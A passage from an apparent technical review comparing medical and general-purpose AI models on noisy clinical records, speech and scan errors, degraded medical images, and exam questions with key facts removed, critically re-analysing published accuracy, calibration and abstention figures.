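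A hospital could test each product on several hundred questions from its own staff, first in clean form and then with the kinds of errors staff make. With 500 questions and an accuracy near 75%, each score would have a margin of error of almost plus or minus four points, so small differences would not justify buying a more expensive product. Vendors also update their models, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. An open matched pair avoids this problem because anyone can rerun the same two models years later.

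## Real records, scanned text and speech transcripts

In the tests so far, researchers created noise by damaging clean questions. Hospital files already contain noise, including abbreviations, half-sentences, paragraphs copied from earlier visits, and words that a scanner or speech recogniser got wrong. Testing on these files shows how models handle errors that actually occur, but a hurried note has no clean copy to compare it with, so researchers can't calculate how much the noise lowers accuracy. If a medical model outperforms the general-purpose model it was trained from on real notes, the reason may be better tolerance of noise or just more medical knowledge.

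Scans and recordings are easier to study because a person can type out the page or conversation, and the typed version can stand in for the clean original.

### Finnish cancer records

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 open models on the records of 183 patients from one Finnish hospital region who had undergone breast cancer screening or treatment. The records were mostly in Finnish, with some English and Latin terms, and had a median length of 1,792 words. The models read each record exactly as the hospital had stored it and answered up to 21 questions about matters such as tumour size or whether the patient had received chemotherapy after surgery. The prompt listed the permitted answers or specified their format. A simple program that chose whichever answer appeared most often in the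 record was right 45.4% of the time, so many questions required more than finding a word.

An oncologist wrote the answer key twice, two months apart, and gave the same answer 87.4% of the time. The researchers dropped the questions whose answers differed, leaving 1,664. This made the key more reliable, but it probably removed many of the passages that even a specialist found hard to read, where prior knowledge of the domain might have mattered most.

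Each question came in two wordings. For example, one asked whether the patient had metastatic disease, and the other asked whether the record contained evidence of metastatic breast cancer. The table compares MedGemma with Gemma 3 models of the same size.

| Model | Accuracy, first wording | Accuracy, second wording | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 68.2% | 83.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | 74.5% | 73.1% | 89.6% |
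| Gemma 3 27B | 92.7% | 92.8% | 96.3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.1% | 90.0% | 94.0% |

The small medical model was more accurate and steadier across wordings than its general counterpart, while the large one was worse on both counts. If the first wording counts as the clean version, MedGemma's excess drop is −3.0 points at the small size and +2.2 at the large one. But neither wording is really cleaner, so these figures reflect sensitivity to phrasing more than tolerance of damage. Saukkoriipi and colleagues concluded that medical training gave no systematic advantage, which seems right.

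A slightly different list of questions could have reversed even MedGemma 4B's lead over Gemma. On the first wording, that lead was about 32 correct answers out of 1,664. MedGemma 4B got 24 more answers right than Gemma on one question, whether the patient had received treatment before surgery, and 19 fewer on another, the code for the tumour's size.

The researchers also sorted the questions into quarters by the length of the record. From the shortest quarter to the longest, Gemma 27B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 89.3% and MedGemma 27B's from 94.1% to 89.6%. The quarters contained different patients, so these drops can't be attributed to length alone, but they can be compared with each other because both models read the same records. They differ by less than a point, with only about 400 questions in each quarter. Both four-billion-parameter models did better on the longest records than on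 the shortest, so the cases must have differed in more than length.

The large models differed much more in calibration. When they chose from a fixed list of answers, Gemma 27B was right 94.1% of the time and MedGemma 27B 93.7%. Gemma's confidence was off by an average of 4.5 points and MedGemma's by 19.3, because MedGemma's average confidence was about 74%, far below its accuracy. If a hospital using MedGemma sent every low-confidence answer to a clinician, clinicians would therefore check many correct answers needlessly. At the small size, MedGemma was better calibrated than Gemma. The paper reports the same accuracy in this test as in an experiment with longer prompts for each of the nine models with results in both, so one set of figures may be mislabelled.

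Two further models, Llama-Poro-2 8B and 70B, had extra training in Finnish. They could read at most 8,192 tokens, so the researchers scored them on only the 955 questions whose records fitted. Their overall scores of 70.2% and 90.6% are therefore not comparable with the 79.9% and 95.3% of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the full set. The shortest quarter of the records allows a fairer comparison because these records fitted every model. On these, the Llama-Poro-2 models scored 74.5% and 92.6%, and the Llama 3.1 models 78.5% and 96.4%. The extra Finnish training may not have caused this gap of about four points, since the two families also had different instruction tuning, but any benefit from it was too small to offset the other differences.

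Even Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate model, made clinically significant errors in 48 of its 1,664 answers. For 16 questions, one wording produced a correct answer and the other a clinically significant error.

### Rare diseases in discharge summaries

In *A hybrid framework with large language models for rare disease phenotyping*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested language models on a task that depends on reading shorthand and negation. They used a dictionary program to find possible mentions of rare diseases in 200 real discharge summaries from a US hospital database. The program found most of the real mentions but also raised many false alarms. These included ambiguous abbreviations, such as "PID", which can mean primary immunodeficiency (rare) or pelvic inflammatory disease (common), and diseases that the note said the patient did not have. Each language model then had to decide from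 the surrounding text which mentions were real. Two experts, with a third to settle disagreements, had labelled 362 mentions.

The study reports precision (the share of accepted mentions that were real), recall (the share of real mentions that the system accepted) and their combination,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The dictionary program alone had a precision of 34%, a recall of 85% and an F1 of 0.487. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall, and show how each model changed the dictionary program's list.

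| Model | Worked examples in prompt | F1 | False alarms removed | Real mentions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No | 0.683 | 68% | 7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | No | 0.557 | 43% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.574 | 57% | 19% |
| BioMistral 7B | No | 0.522 | 39% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | 0.749 | 80% | 6% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Yes | 0.673 | 82% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 0.589 | 68% | 25% |
| BioMistral 7B | Yes | 0.590 | 59% | 18% |

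Without examples, both medical models accepted many more false positives than the general models did. This could reflect a domain prior, if medical training had made the models quick to read an abbreviation as a disease, or simply a tendency to answer yes. The second explanation looks at least as likely, because examples took OpenBioLLM from accepting too much to rejecting almost a quarter of the real mentions, and a few examples can't have taught it much medicine. Wu and colleagues attribute the medical models' results to poor understanding of both the instructions and the reports.

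When the researchers added a definition of each disease to the prompt, F1 barely changed, rising by 0.008 for BioMistral and falling by 0.002 for OpenBioLLM. A definition of primary immunodeficiency doesn't reveal what "PID" means in a particular note. Giving the models only part of the note usually helped more, although some diagnoses depended on details scattered throughout it.

The study is small and gives no margins of error. It also reports each model's best result over different numbers of examples, so the tie between Mistral and BioMistral is weak evidence that they perform equally well. As the exam comparisons showed, OpenBioLLM 8B was built from the base version of Llama 3, so missing instruction tuning may explain part of its deficit.

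### Seizure descriptions and the emergency department

Some clinical text is little more than fragments. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,268 short descriptions of seizures from published surgical cases, such as "Version to the right" and "Feeling in his head". The models had to identify which of seven brain regions each seizure began in. The researchers first expanded some abbreviations, turning "Sz" into "seizure", which removed noise that a specialised model might have handled well.

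The most useful comparison is between Llama 3 70B and OpenBioLLM 70B, whose scores Yuan and colleagues reproduce from an earlier study, SemioLLM. The scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, weighted by how often each region occurs. Which model scored higher at reading fragments depended on the prompting method. OpenBioLLM trailed by 1.3 points with a plain prompt and by 3.4 with worked examples, but led by 3.0 when the prompt asked for reasoning and by 4.4 when the answer combined several attempts.

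The smaller OpenBioLLM 8B, which Yuan and colleagues ran themselves, scored from 20.6 to 44.4 across the standard prompts. With their most elaborate prompt, only 36% of its outputs fully followed the required format. A simple program that copied the labels of similarly worded descriptions scored 55.7, more than any of the language models, and 49.0 when it could not use descriptions from the same publication. Because the models' scores were this close to those of word matching, the test is weak evidence of how well any of them understood the fragments.

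Real emergency notes are also terse. The benchmark in *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains none of them, though it is often taken to be about them. Wang, Wu and colleagues compared nine general-purpose and eight medical models on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and a set of medical abstracts. On MedQA, the general-purpose models averaged 50.5% and the medical models 37.5%. They concluded that emergency departments may not need medical fine-tuning.

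Most of that gap comes from the choice of models. Two of the eight medical models summarise text, one simplifies it and one picks out medical terms in Chinese. These four scored between 25% and 28% on MedQA, about the same as guessing. Without them, the medical average is 48.0%. Llama 3 8B scored 59.7% and two medical versions of it scored 57.2% and 54.6%, a similar result to the older matched pairs on exam questions. Wang and colleagues say that small models miss the nuances of emergency language, such as the difference between "abdominal pain with guarding" and non-specific abdominal pain, but their benchmark would need triage notes to test that.

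### Scanning errors

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image of a page into text. Researchers measure its mistakes against a version that a person has typed:

character error rate = (wrong + missing + added characters) / characters in the original.

*Named Entity Recognition and Classification on Historical Documents* (2021), a survey of programs that find the names of people and places in old texts, describes an experiment that ran the same program on the same text at several levels of scanning quality. The program's F1 score fell by 30 points when the character error rate rose from 7% to 20%.

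The fall was this steep because a name survives intact only if every character in it is correct. If each character independently has a chance c of being wrong, an eight-letter name survives with probability (1 − c)⁸.

| Character error rate | Eight-letter names left intact |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 7% | 56% |
| 20% | 17% |

As the error rate rises from 7% to 20%, the share of intact names falls by 39 points, somewhat more than the program's score. The program may have recognised some damaged names from their context. Real errors also tend to cluster, for example around a stain, which leaves more of the other words untouched. The experiment used an older kind of neural network and did not compare specialised with general models. But it suggests that testing robustness at a single error rate could miss most of what happens, because a model's advantage might appear only when words are damaged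 but still recoverable.

### Dictated prescriptions

Speech recognition has a similar measure, the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words. *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021) reports that rates of 30% to 40% were typical for spontaneous medical conversations, although fillers such as "um" inflated them. *Benchmarking von ASR-Modellen im deutschen medizinischen Kontext* (2026), a test on German medical speech, found that the best systems had some error rates in the low single digits. Specialist terms and poor acoustics caused most of the remaining errors.

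Word error rate counts a lost "um" and a lost "not" equally, though only the lost "not" could reverse a diagnosis, so a low rate is not always reassuring. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) doubted that word error rate captures clinical impact, so in *WER is Unaware* they had clinicians compare automatic transcripts with what doctors and patients said and label the clinical impact of each discrepancy.

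The best example of a matched pair of models tested on both clean and transcribed text comes from an older paper, *Medication Error Detection Using Contextual Language Models* (Jiang and Poellabauer, 2022). The researchers trained BERT and BioBERT, a version of BERT with continued pretraining on biomedical articles, to judge whether a prescription suited a patient's diagnosis. They tested both on typed prescriptions and on speech-recognition transcripts of a synthetic voice reading the same prescriptions, which had a word error rate of 28.69%. They also tried each model with an extra layer that processes the words in sequence.

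| Model | Typed | Dictated | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.63% | 77.59% | 19.04 |
| BioBERT | 96.33% | 79.55% | 16.78 |
| BERT, extra layer | 96.45% | 75.79% | 20.66 |
| BioBERT, extra layer | 96.53% | 75.08% | 21.45 |

In the simpler design, BioBERT was slightly worse on typed text and two points better on transcripts, an excess drop of −2.3 points. We would expect this if medical knowledge helped with damaged input. With the extra layer, however, the excess drop was +0.8 points. Medical pretraining may have helped, but any benefit was too small to remain after a minor change in the design.

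The answer key also changed between the two tests. Jiang and Poellabauer relabelled a prescription as invalid if the recogniser had garbled a drug name, a dose or an instruction, for example by turning "Lopressor", a heart drug, into "blood pressure". That makes sense for a safety check, because the system should raise an alarm in such cases. But about 3,700 of the 13,755 valid prescriptions became invalid, so the drop in accuracy reflects both the noise and a harder task. A program that rejected everything would have scored about 50% on the typed test and 64% on the dictated one.

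The typed scores are probably too high. To balance the data, the researchers made ten copies of every valid pair of diagnosis and prescription before splitting the data into training and test sets. If they split it at random, nearly every valid pair in the test set also appeared in training. Memorised wording would help much more on typed text than on a garbled transcript, which would exaggerate the drop for both models. Even the better version of BioBERT rejected 40% of the dictated prescriptions that were still valid.

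Transcription errors may do less harm in real conversations than in single prescriptions, where a doctor might dictate the dose only once. *Extracting Symptoms and their Status from Clinical Conversations* (2019), which used transcripts with a word error rate of about 20%, notes that patients often mention the same symptom several times in different ways. If a speech recogniser had an independent one in five chance of garbling each mention, it would garble both of two mentions only one time in 25.

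### Matching the subject or the style

BioBERT and BioMistral were trained on journal articles, which cover the same subject as prescriptions and discharge summaries but in a different style. A model trained on articles could answer detailed questions about primary immunodeficiency and still fail to recognise the term when a note abbreviates it to "PID". The results for BioMistral and the earlier abbreviation tests are consistent with this explanation.

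Old documents provide the clearest evidence that matching the style helps. *A Benchmark of Nested Named Entity Recognition Approaches in Historical Structured Documents* (2023) studied nineteenth-century directories. It continued the pretraining of CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, on scanned text from the same field that still contained scanning errors, then fine-tuned the model on labelled examples that also contained errors. The resulting model tolerated noise better than one without this specialisation. The extra text matched the test in subject, style and type of damage, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. Fine-tuning on noisy examples might also have been enough without the extra pretraining.

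*Data Centric Domain Adaptation for Historical Text with OCR Errors* (2021) reports a similar gain from a similar mixture. The researchers combined word representations learned from historical text with artificial scanning errors in the training data. On names with real scanning errors, the combined system beat two systems trained on data from a different domain. Both results concern small models that find names in archives. Even for this task, *Investigating OCR-Sensitive Neurons to Improve Entity Recognition in Historical Documents* (2024) still describes robustness to scanning errors as largely unresolved.

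In a hospital, the equivalent would be a model trained on clinical notes, such as GatorTronLlama. A fair test would take two copies of the same parent model and train one further on journal articles and the other on an equal amount of clinical notes. All three models would then answer questions about real notes and about the same notes written out in full by clinicians. If the copy trained on notes lost less accuracy on the real notes than the copy trained on articles, the style of the training text would matter in its own right.

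Style can also vary within clinical notes. "PID", like "MS" in the earlier example, can mean different diseases in different departments. Scanned text varies too, because libraries and archives digitise their collections at different times with different software, and each program produces different errors. Scanned contracts and accounts may pose another problem, since one wrong digit can change a sum and still leave a plausible sentence.

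## Degraded medical images

A vision-language model takes an image and a text, such as a chest X-ray and the question "Is there a collapsed lung?", and answers in words. An image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into a form the language model can process alongside the question. MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B work this way.

Researchers can control degradation more finely in images than in text. Software can blur the same X-ray at five strengths while the question and answer key stay the same, and a clean original always exists, which is not true of a hurried hospital note. Too much blur destroys the finding, however, and the model should then say that the image is unreadable.

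### Setting the strength of the damage

*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three medical models (LLaVA-Med, MedGemma and MedGemma 1.5) and two general-purpose ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini). It simulated 40 kinds of image damage. Twelve of these, including blur, noise, low contrast and pixelation, can affect any image. The other 28 imitate the faults of particular equipment, such as the streaks that metal implants cause in CT scans, ghosting in MRI and acoustic shadows in ultrasound.

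The researchers used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and falls as they diverge, to make blurred and noisy images comparable. The mildest of five damage levels corresponded to a similarity of 0.90 to 0.98 with the original image, and the most severe to 0.50 to 0.59. A program searched for the settings that put each kind of damage in the range for each level, although some kinds never reached the most severe range.

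Similarity across a whole image does not reliably show whether a small finding is still visible. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, instead asked three radiologists to set the levels of degradation. At the first level, the features needed for a diagnosis remain intact, and at the second, a diagnosis is difficult but still feasible. The radiologists also reviewed the degraded images and rejected those that no longer showed what was needed to answer the question. About 8.3% of the image-question pairs failed this check or could be answered without the image, so a test that relies on similarity alone probably contains some unanswerable questions.

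### A loss of 54%

The models in MedFM-Robust answered questions about images, wrote captions and drew boxes around findings. Captions barely changed under any kind of damage. On the questions, which came from OmniMedVQA, Gemini's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 30.9%, a loss of 36.1 points, or 54% of its accuracy on clean images. The medical models lost fewer than eight points, or less than 20% of their clean accuracy. MedGemma lost the least, at 3.1 points.

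The contrast between medical and general-purpose models depends entirely on Gemini, so it is not good evidence for specialisation. GPT-4o mini is also a general-purpose model, and it lost only 12% of its clean accuracy, falling from 50.0% to about 44%.

The medical models also had less accuracy to lose. Cui and colleagues give these models' accuracy on undamaged images only in a chart, but describe the general-purpose models as more accurate. If that holds for both general-purpose models, every medical model started below 50%. On questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%, MedGemma would have lost about a fifth of its lead over guessing if it started at 40%, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4o mini and 86% for Gemini. It would then have been about as stable as GPT-4o mini, but less accurate on damaged images. It would have been more accurate than Gemini on those images from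 any starting point above 34%.

Gemini's result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's average. The paper reports that the two most harmful kinds of damage, motion blur and Gaussian blur, lower scores on these questions by around eight points. But Gemini lost 36.1 points, GPT-4o mini six and MedGemma three, so the average loss across all five models would exceed nine points unless one of the other two improved. Either the eight-point figure leaves Gemini out, or Gemini's loss comes from harsher conditions. Gemini may also have declined to answer when the image was poor. A refusal would count as an error here, although it might be the safest response to a ruined scan.

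The study did not test Gemma 3 or the general-purpose LLaVA, so it can't isolate the effect of medical training. Differences between image encoders particularly complicate comparisons of unrelated models. *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of questions about medical images, reports that the choice of encoder alone changed the robustness drop by up to 25%.

### Locating a finding

To locate a finding, a model has to draw a box around it. Its score depends on the overlap between its box and the correct one:

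overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box.

An answer counts as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5. A box of the right size fails if it is off to one side by more than a third of its width, so a modest loss of precision can turn many right answers into wrong ones.

Cui and colleagues first fine-tuned the medical models for this task with LoRA, which learns only a small correction to the original parameters. On damaged images, MedGemma's accuracy then fell from 65.4% to 22.3% and MedGemma 1.5's from 69.2% to 29.0%, so both were far less stable here than on questions. They still did better on damaged images than the general-purpose models, which were not fine-tuned for the task and scored between 0% and 10%.

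The researchers conclude that fine-tuning improves performance on a task but reduces robustness. These results can't establish that, because answering a question and placing a box are different tasks, and placing a box depends much more on fine detail. A fair test would compare several ways of fine-tuning on one task, as the paper does for segmentation, in which a model traces the exact outline of a tumour or an organ. It reports that LoRA lost nearly twice as much overlap as full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters.

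One of the two segmentation models accounts for most of the gap. The table gives the average overlap lost to the general kinds of damage, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Segmentation model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| MedSAM | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| SAM-Med2D | 0.019 | 0.051 |

With MedSAM, LoRA lost less performance than full fine-tuning on three of the five image sets. With SAM-Med2D, LoRA was also much worse on clean images. On pictures of the bowel, for instance, it scored 0.628, compared with 0.826 for full fine-tuning. It seems more likely that LoRA worked badly for SAM-Med2D than that it traded robustness for accuracy.

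### Classifiers with nothing to lose

An older family of models makes the effect of a low starting point easy to see. CLIP, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, doesn't write answers. It turns an image and each possible label into lists of numbers and picks the label whose list points in the direction closest to the image's. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, compared it with medical models of the same type, using seven kinds of damage at five strengths. Their main measure is

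corruption error = 100 × model's errors on damaged images / CLIP's errors on the same images.

CLIP scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. The measure compares error rates on damaged images, so a model can score well even if it is much less accurate on them than on clean images.

The researchers also propose a remedy, RobustMedCLIP. It builds on BioMedCLIP, a medical model trained on 15 million images and captions from biomedical articles. They fine-tuned BioMedCLIP's image encoder with LoRA on 10% of the training images for each task, all of them clean. The table gives accuracy on clean images, followed by average accuracy on damaged ones.

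| Images | Guessing | CLIP | BioMedCLIP | RobustMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 12.5% | 17.8 → 18.4 | 8.6 → 8.3 | 80.1 → 42.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 33.3% | 37.5 → 37.0 | 37.5 → 38.0 | 60.9 → 50.8 |
| Retinal scans | 25% | 24.3 → 24.9 | 20.7 → 22.1 | 67.7 → 48.2 |
| Mammograms | 50% | 41.1 → 42.2 | 46.9 → 48.6 | 60.7 → 60.6 |

CLIP and BioMedCLIP lost almost no accuracy on degraded images because they could hardly do these tasks even on clean ones, so the small drop is not evidence of robustness. On photographs of the retina, which are either normal or abnormal, BioMedCLIP scored the same 20.94% under most kinds of damage, and another medical model, UniMedCLIP, scored 79.06% under one of them. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if one model called every eye normal and the other called every eye abnormal.

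RobustMedCLIP lost 37 points when images of blood cells were damaged, but it was still by far the best of the three models on damaged images. More training images mainly raised its accuracy on clean images. Trained on 1% of the images, it scored 46.4% on clean images of blood cells and 31.2% on damaged ones. Trained on 10%, it scored 34 points higher on the clean images but less than 12 points higher on the damaged ones. RobustMedCLIP also failed in some tests. On a second set of retinal photographs, it averaged 14.1% on damaged images, while plain CLIP averaged 35.5%.

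Imam and colleagues say the fine-tuning countered the effects of damage, but most of the gain probably came from learning the tasks, since the training and test images came from the same collections. They did not give CLIP the same fine-tuning. The comparison of clinical search models was similarly uneven, because only some of those models had trained on sentence matching.

### Two medical models from the same parent

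*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) compares two medical models, Lingshu 7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision 7B, with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the general-purpose model on which both are based. All three answered 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the image showed a collapsed lung. The correct answer was "yes" for exactly half of the questions.

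The test included a blank grey image, the most extreme damage. Every model answered "no" to it, which would be right half the time. The last two columns are calculated from that.

| Model | Accuracy, real X-rays | Collapsed lungs found | Accuracy, blank images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (parent) | 51.8% | 0 of 432 | 50% | 1.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 53.4% | 0 of 432 | 50% | 3.4 |
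| Lingshu | 62.0% | 67% | 50% | 12.0 |

When the X-ray is removed, Lingshu's score falls 10.2 points more than that of its parent, Qwen, yet Lingshu is clearly the better model. Qwen loses almost nothing because it made so little use of the X-ray in the first place.

Kale and Bajwa use a measure that avoids this trap. They replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the right answer was the opposite, and separately made harmless changes to the original, such as rotating it by up to two degrees or altering its brightness by 5%. Then they calculated

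dependence on the image = share of answers that change after the swap − share that change after the harmless edit.

A model that always answers "no" receives no score, because its answers never change. Lingshu scored 0.457, HuatuoGPT-Vision 0.091 and Qwen 0.075. Medical training made Lingshu much more responsive to the image but hardly affected HuatuoGPT-Vision, so the starting model and the general subject of the training don't determine how responsive a model becomes.

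Poor image perception does not fully explain Qwen's failure either. Under four different prompts, it answered "no" for every collapsed lung, with an average confidence of 97.6% on a set where it was right half the time. Yet a simple classifier trained on its internal activations could detect the condition to some extent, so at least part of the evidence had reached the language model without affecting its answer. The problem is comparable to that of the older medical text models that had learned an answer but could not give it in the required form.

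### Newer models

MedQ-Deg covers 40 models, far more than the other tests, including ten medical models and two commercial general-purpose models from late 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 24,894 questions, accuracy generally fell as the image damage got worse, but confidence didn't fall to match. Liu, Ning and colleagues report this overconfidence in models of every kind, so neither recent general-purpose training nor medical training seems to prevent it.

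Their measure of confidence needs some care. They ask each question several times and treat consistent answers as confident ones:

confidence = 1 − entropy of the answers / largest possible entropy.

Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and largest when they are spread evenly over the options. If a model answers a four-option question correctly 70% of the time and otherwise picks the same wrong option, its confidence is only 0.56. A model that always gives the same answer has a confidence of 1, even if it ignores the image. The gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore an inexact measure of overconfidence, though a gap that widens as images are damaged is still a bad sign. The 40 models include MedGemma and Gemma 3 at two sizes, and Lingshu and Qwen2.5-VL at 32 billion parameters, so the same data could be used to calculate the excess drops that MedFM-Robust lacks.

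General-purpose models no longer have a secure lead on clean images either. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) reports that several open models beat GPT-5.2 on OmniMedVQA, the source of the questions in MedFM-Robust, and attributes this to domain-specific training. However, adding misleading information to the input made most models considerably worse, including the medical models Hulu-Med and Lingshu, which were accurate without it. Versions of Aloe-Vision trained to resist such information did better. This resistance training used only FracAtlas, a collection of fracture X-rays, but the benefit extended to other specialties and types of image.

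Text can also distort a model's judgement of an image. In *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026), 11 general-purpose and five medical models rated image quality from 1 to 5. Telling the models that an image came from a world-class institution raised the ratings of clean images by 17% on average, and mentioning an old device lowered them by 15%. The largest changes were a 96% rise for a general-purpose InternVL model and a 38% fall for MedGemma.

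Pixelation lowered the ratings by 21% on average. A pixelated image deserves a lower rating, although Ouaari and colleagues describe the drop as a loss of performance. It is more worrying that some models raised their ratings of damaged mammograms by up to 31%.

### From pixels to words

The problem of a low starting point applies equally to text, and the swap test has a text equivalent. A researcher could change a fact, such as a patient's potassium level, so that the correct answer reverses, and separately add a harmless typo, then check that the model's answer changes only in the first case.

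The size of a model's losses from typos is a poor guide to the size of its losses from blur, because a typo changes the tokens that the language model receives, while blur passes through an image encoder. Sentences also contain redundancy that X-rays often lack. The words around the misspelling "ceftriaxnoe" help to identify the drug, but if noise hides the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, the rest of the image may not show the collapse.

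Medical training may also improve performance more on images than on text. Lingshu was ten points more accurate than its parent on X-rays, whereas the older medical text models led their parents by only 1.6 points on exam questions after task fine-tuning. If so, a text model would have less ability gained from medical training to lose when its input is degraded.

A photographed page would combine the two kinds of test. MedGemma 4B and Gemma 3 4B could both answer questions about a discharge summary from images of it at several levels of blur. A domain prior would be most likely to help at the level where the drug names are hard to read but still recoverable from context.

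## Questions with essential information missing

A reader can often work out a misspelled drug name or a blurred word from the surrounding text, but not a test result that nobody wrote down. A model that lacks a necessary fact can guess, decline to answer or ask for the fact, but only a guess can earn credit under ordinary accuracy scoring.

### When a correct guess is unsafe

In the earlier ceftriaxone example, a model could guess the child's weight and still match the answer key, so deleting the weight would not lower accuracy.

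A high chance of being right doesn't settle whether to guess. Guessing makes sense only if

probability of error × harm from an error < cost of asking.

Suppose a question about a 30-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure omits her pregnancy test result, and the model would recommend lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug that can harm a fetus. If 5% of such patients are pregnant, and a wrong prescription does 100 times as much harm as waiting for a test, the expected harm of prescribing without the result is 0.05 × 100 = 5 times that of waiting. The model should therefore request a test result, even though its recommendation would be right 95% of the time.

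Accuracy can also favour the less safe of two models. Suppose 100 questions each lack a necessary fact. A specialised model guesses every time and matches the original answer key on 60. Its parent asks for the missing fact on 70 and guesses on the other 30, matching the key on 15. The specialised model has the higher accuracy, 60% against 15%, but it also gives more wrong answers, 40 against 15.

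### Four versions of each question

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built a test called MedAbstain to separate the effect of a missing fact from the effect of being allowed to abstain. They used 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical exam questions. Each question has four versions:

- the original
- the original with an added option to abstain
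- the question with one key fact removed
- the question with the fact removed and the option to abstain added

GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one a reader would most need to reach the known answer, and rewrote the question without it. The answer key stayed the same, so abstention counts as an error in the accuracy figures even when the question is incomplete.

Annotators checked a sample of 50 questions and rated the importance of the removed facts from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (essential). The average rating was 2.39 and the median was 3. The annotators judged abstention appropriate in 38 of the 49 cases they labelled (77.55%). In the other 11, they thought a clinician could still answer with confidence.

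In the same 49 cases, the Qwen-family model under review abstained seven times, and the annotators agreed with five of those decisions. Its precision was therefore 5/7 (71.43%), and its recall was 5/38 (13.16%). Seven abstentions are too few to estimate the precision precisely, and its 95% interval runs from 29% to 96%. The recall is low even at the top of its interval, about 28%.

The instructions may explain some of this reluctance. The basic prompt stated that exactly one option was correct and instructed models to make their "best effort" to select it. It included no instruction to abstain if the question lacked a necessary fact.

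The table gives results on MedQA without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The accuracies come from the versions without an option to abstain, and the abstention rates from those with one.

| Model | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, fact removed | Abstention, complete | Abstention, fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.7% | 32.6% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.6% | 45.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
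| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 56.2% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.3% | 42.8% | 38.2% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61.1% | 47.7% | 13.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.1% | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |

MedGemma and Gemma are the closest to a matched pair here. When a fact was removed, MedGemma's accuracy fell by 7.5 points and Gemma's by 6.1, and the 1.4-point difference could easily be chance with about 705 test questions. MedGemma was more accurate with a fact missing than Gemma was on complete questions. Its medical knowledge evidently helped it to guess, but there is no sign that this knowledge helped it to recognise that a fact was missing. The human check suggests that abstention was appropriate on most of the incomplete questions, but MedGemma abstained on only about seven of them and Gemma on about 17. The results on AMBOSS were similar, with drops of 7.1 points for MedGemma and 6.6 for Gemma, and abstention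 rates of 0.4% and 1.4%.

A high abstention rate does not always indicate good judgement. Qwen2.5 7B abstained on nearly half of the incomplete questions, but also on 38% of the complete ones, so removing a necessary fact raised its rate by only 11 percentage points. Worked examples did not reliably help: they lowered Qwen's abstention rate on incomplete questions to 21.8% but raised Llama's to 7.4%.

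Some of the published figures look unreliable. The four OpenAI models reportedly never abstained, which may be true but could also reflect a recording problem. With step-by-step reasoning and no worked examples, GPT-4.1's MedQA results are identical to four decimal places with and without the missing fact, which suggests a copying error. Machcha and colleagues also report that Qwen's thinking mode slightly reduced abstention, in line with AbstentionBench, a broader test of unanswerable questions. However, every AMBOSS figure they give for Qwen3 8B in thinking mode is exactly the average of its ordinary results with and without worked examples, so those figures probably don't measure thinking mode at all.

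### Sets of possible answers

A model that never abstains may still be less certain when a fact is missing. To measure this, Machcha and colleagues used conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate answers instead of one. It first gives each option y for a question x a score:

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to that option. Likely options get low scores. The researchers run the model on calibration questions with known answers and find the cut-off q that is high enough to include the right answer's score in 90% of cases. The set for a new question contains every option that meets the cut-off:

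C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

With a permitted error rate α of 0.1, the method guarantees that

P(right answer is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α = 90%.

With a cut-off of 0.85, for example, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the four options have probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, the set contains one answer. If they have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, it contains three, and the larger set means greater uncertainty.

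The researchers also tried a second score, which adds an option's probability to those of every more likely option. In the first example, the scores are 0.80, 0.90, 0.96 and 1.00, so a cut-off of 0.95 would admit two answers. In the second, they are 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00, and the same cut-off would admit three answers, as with the first score.

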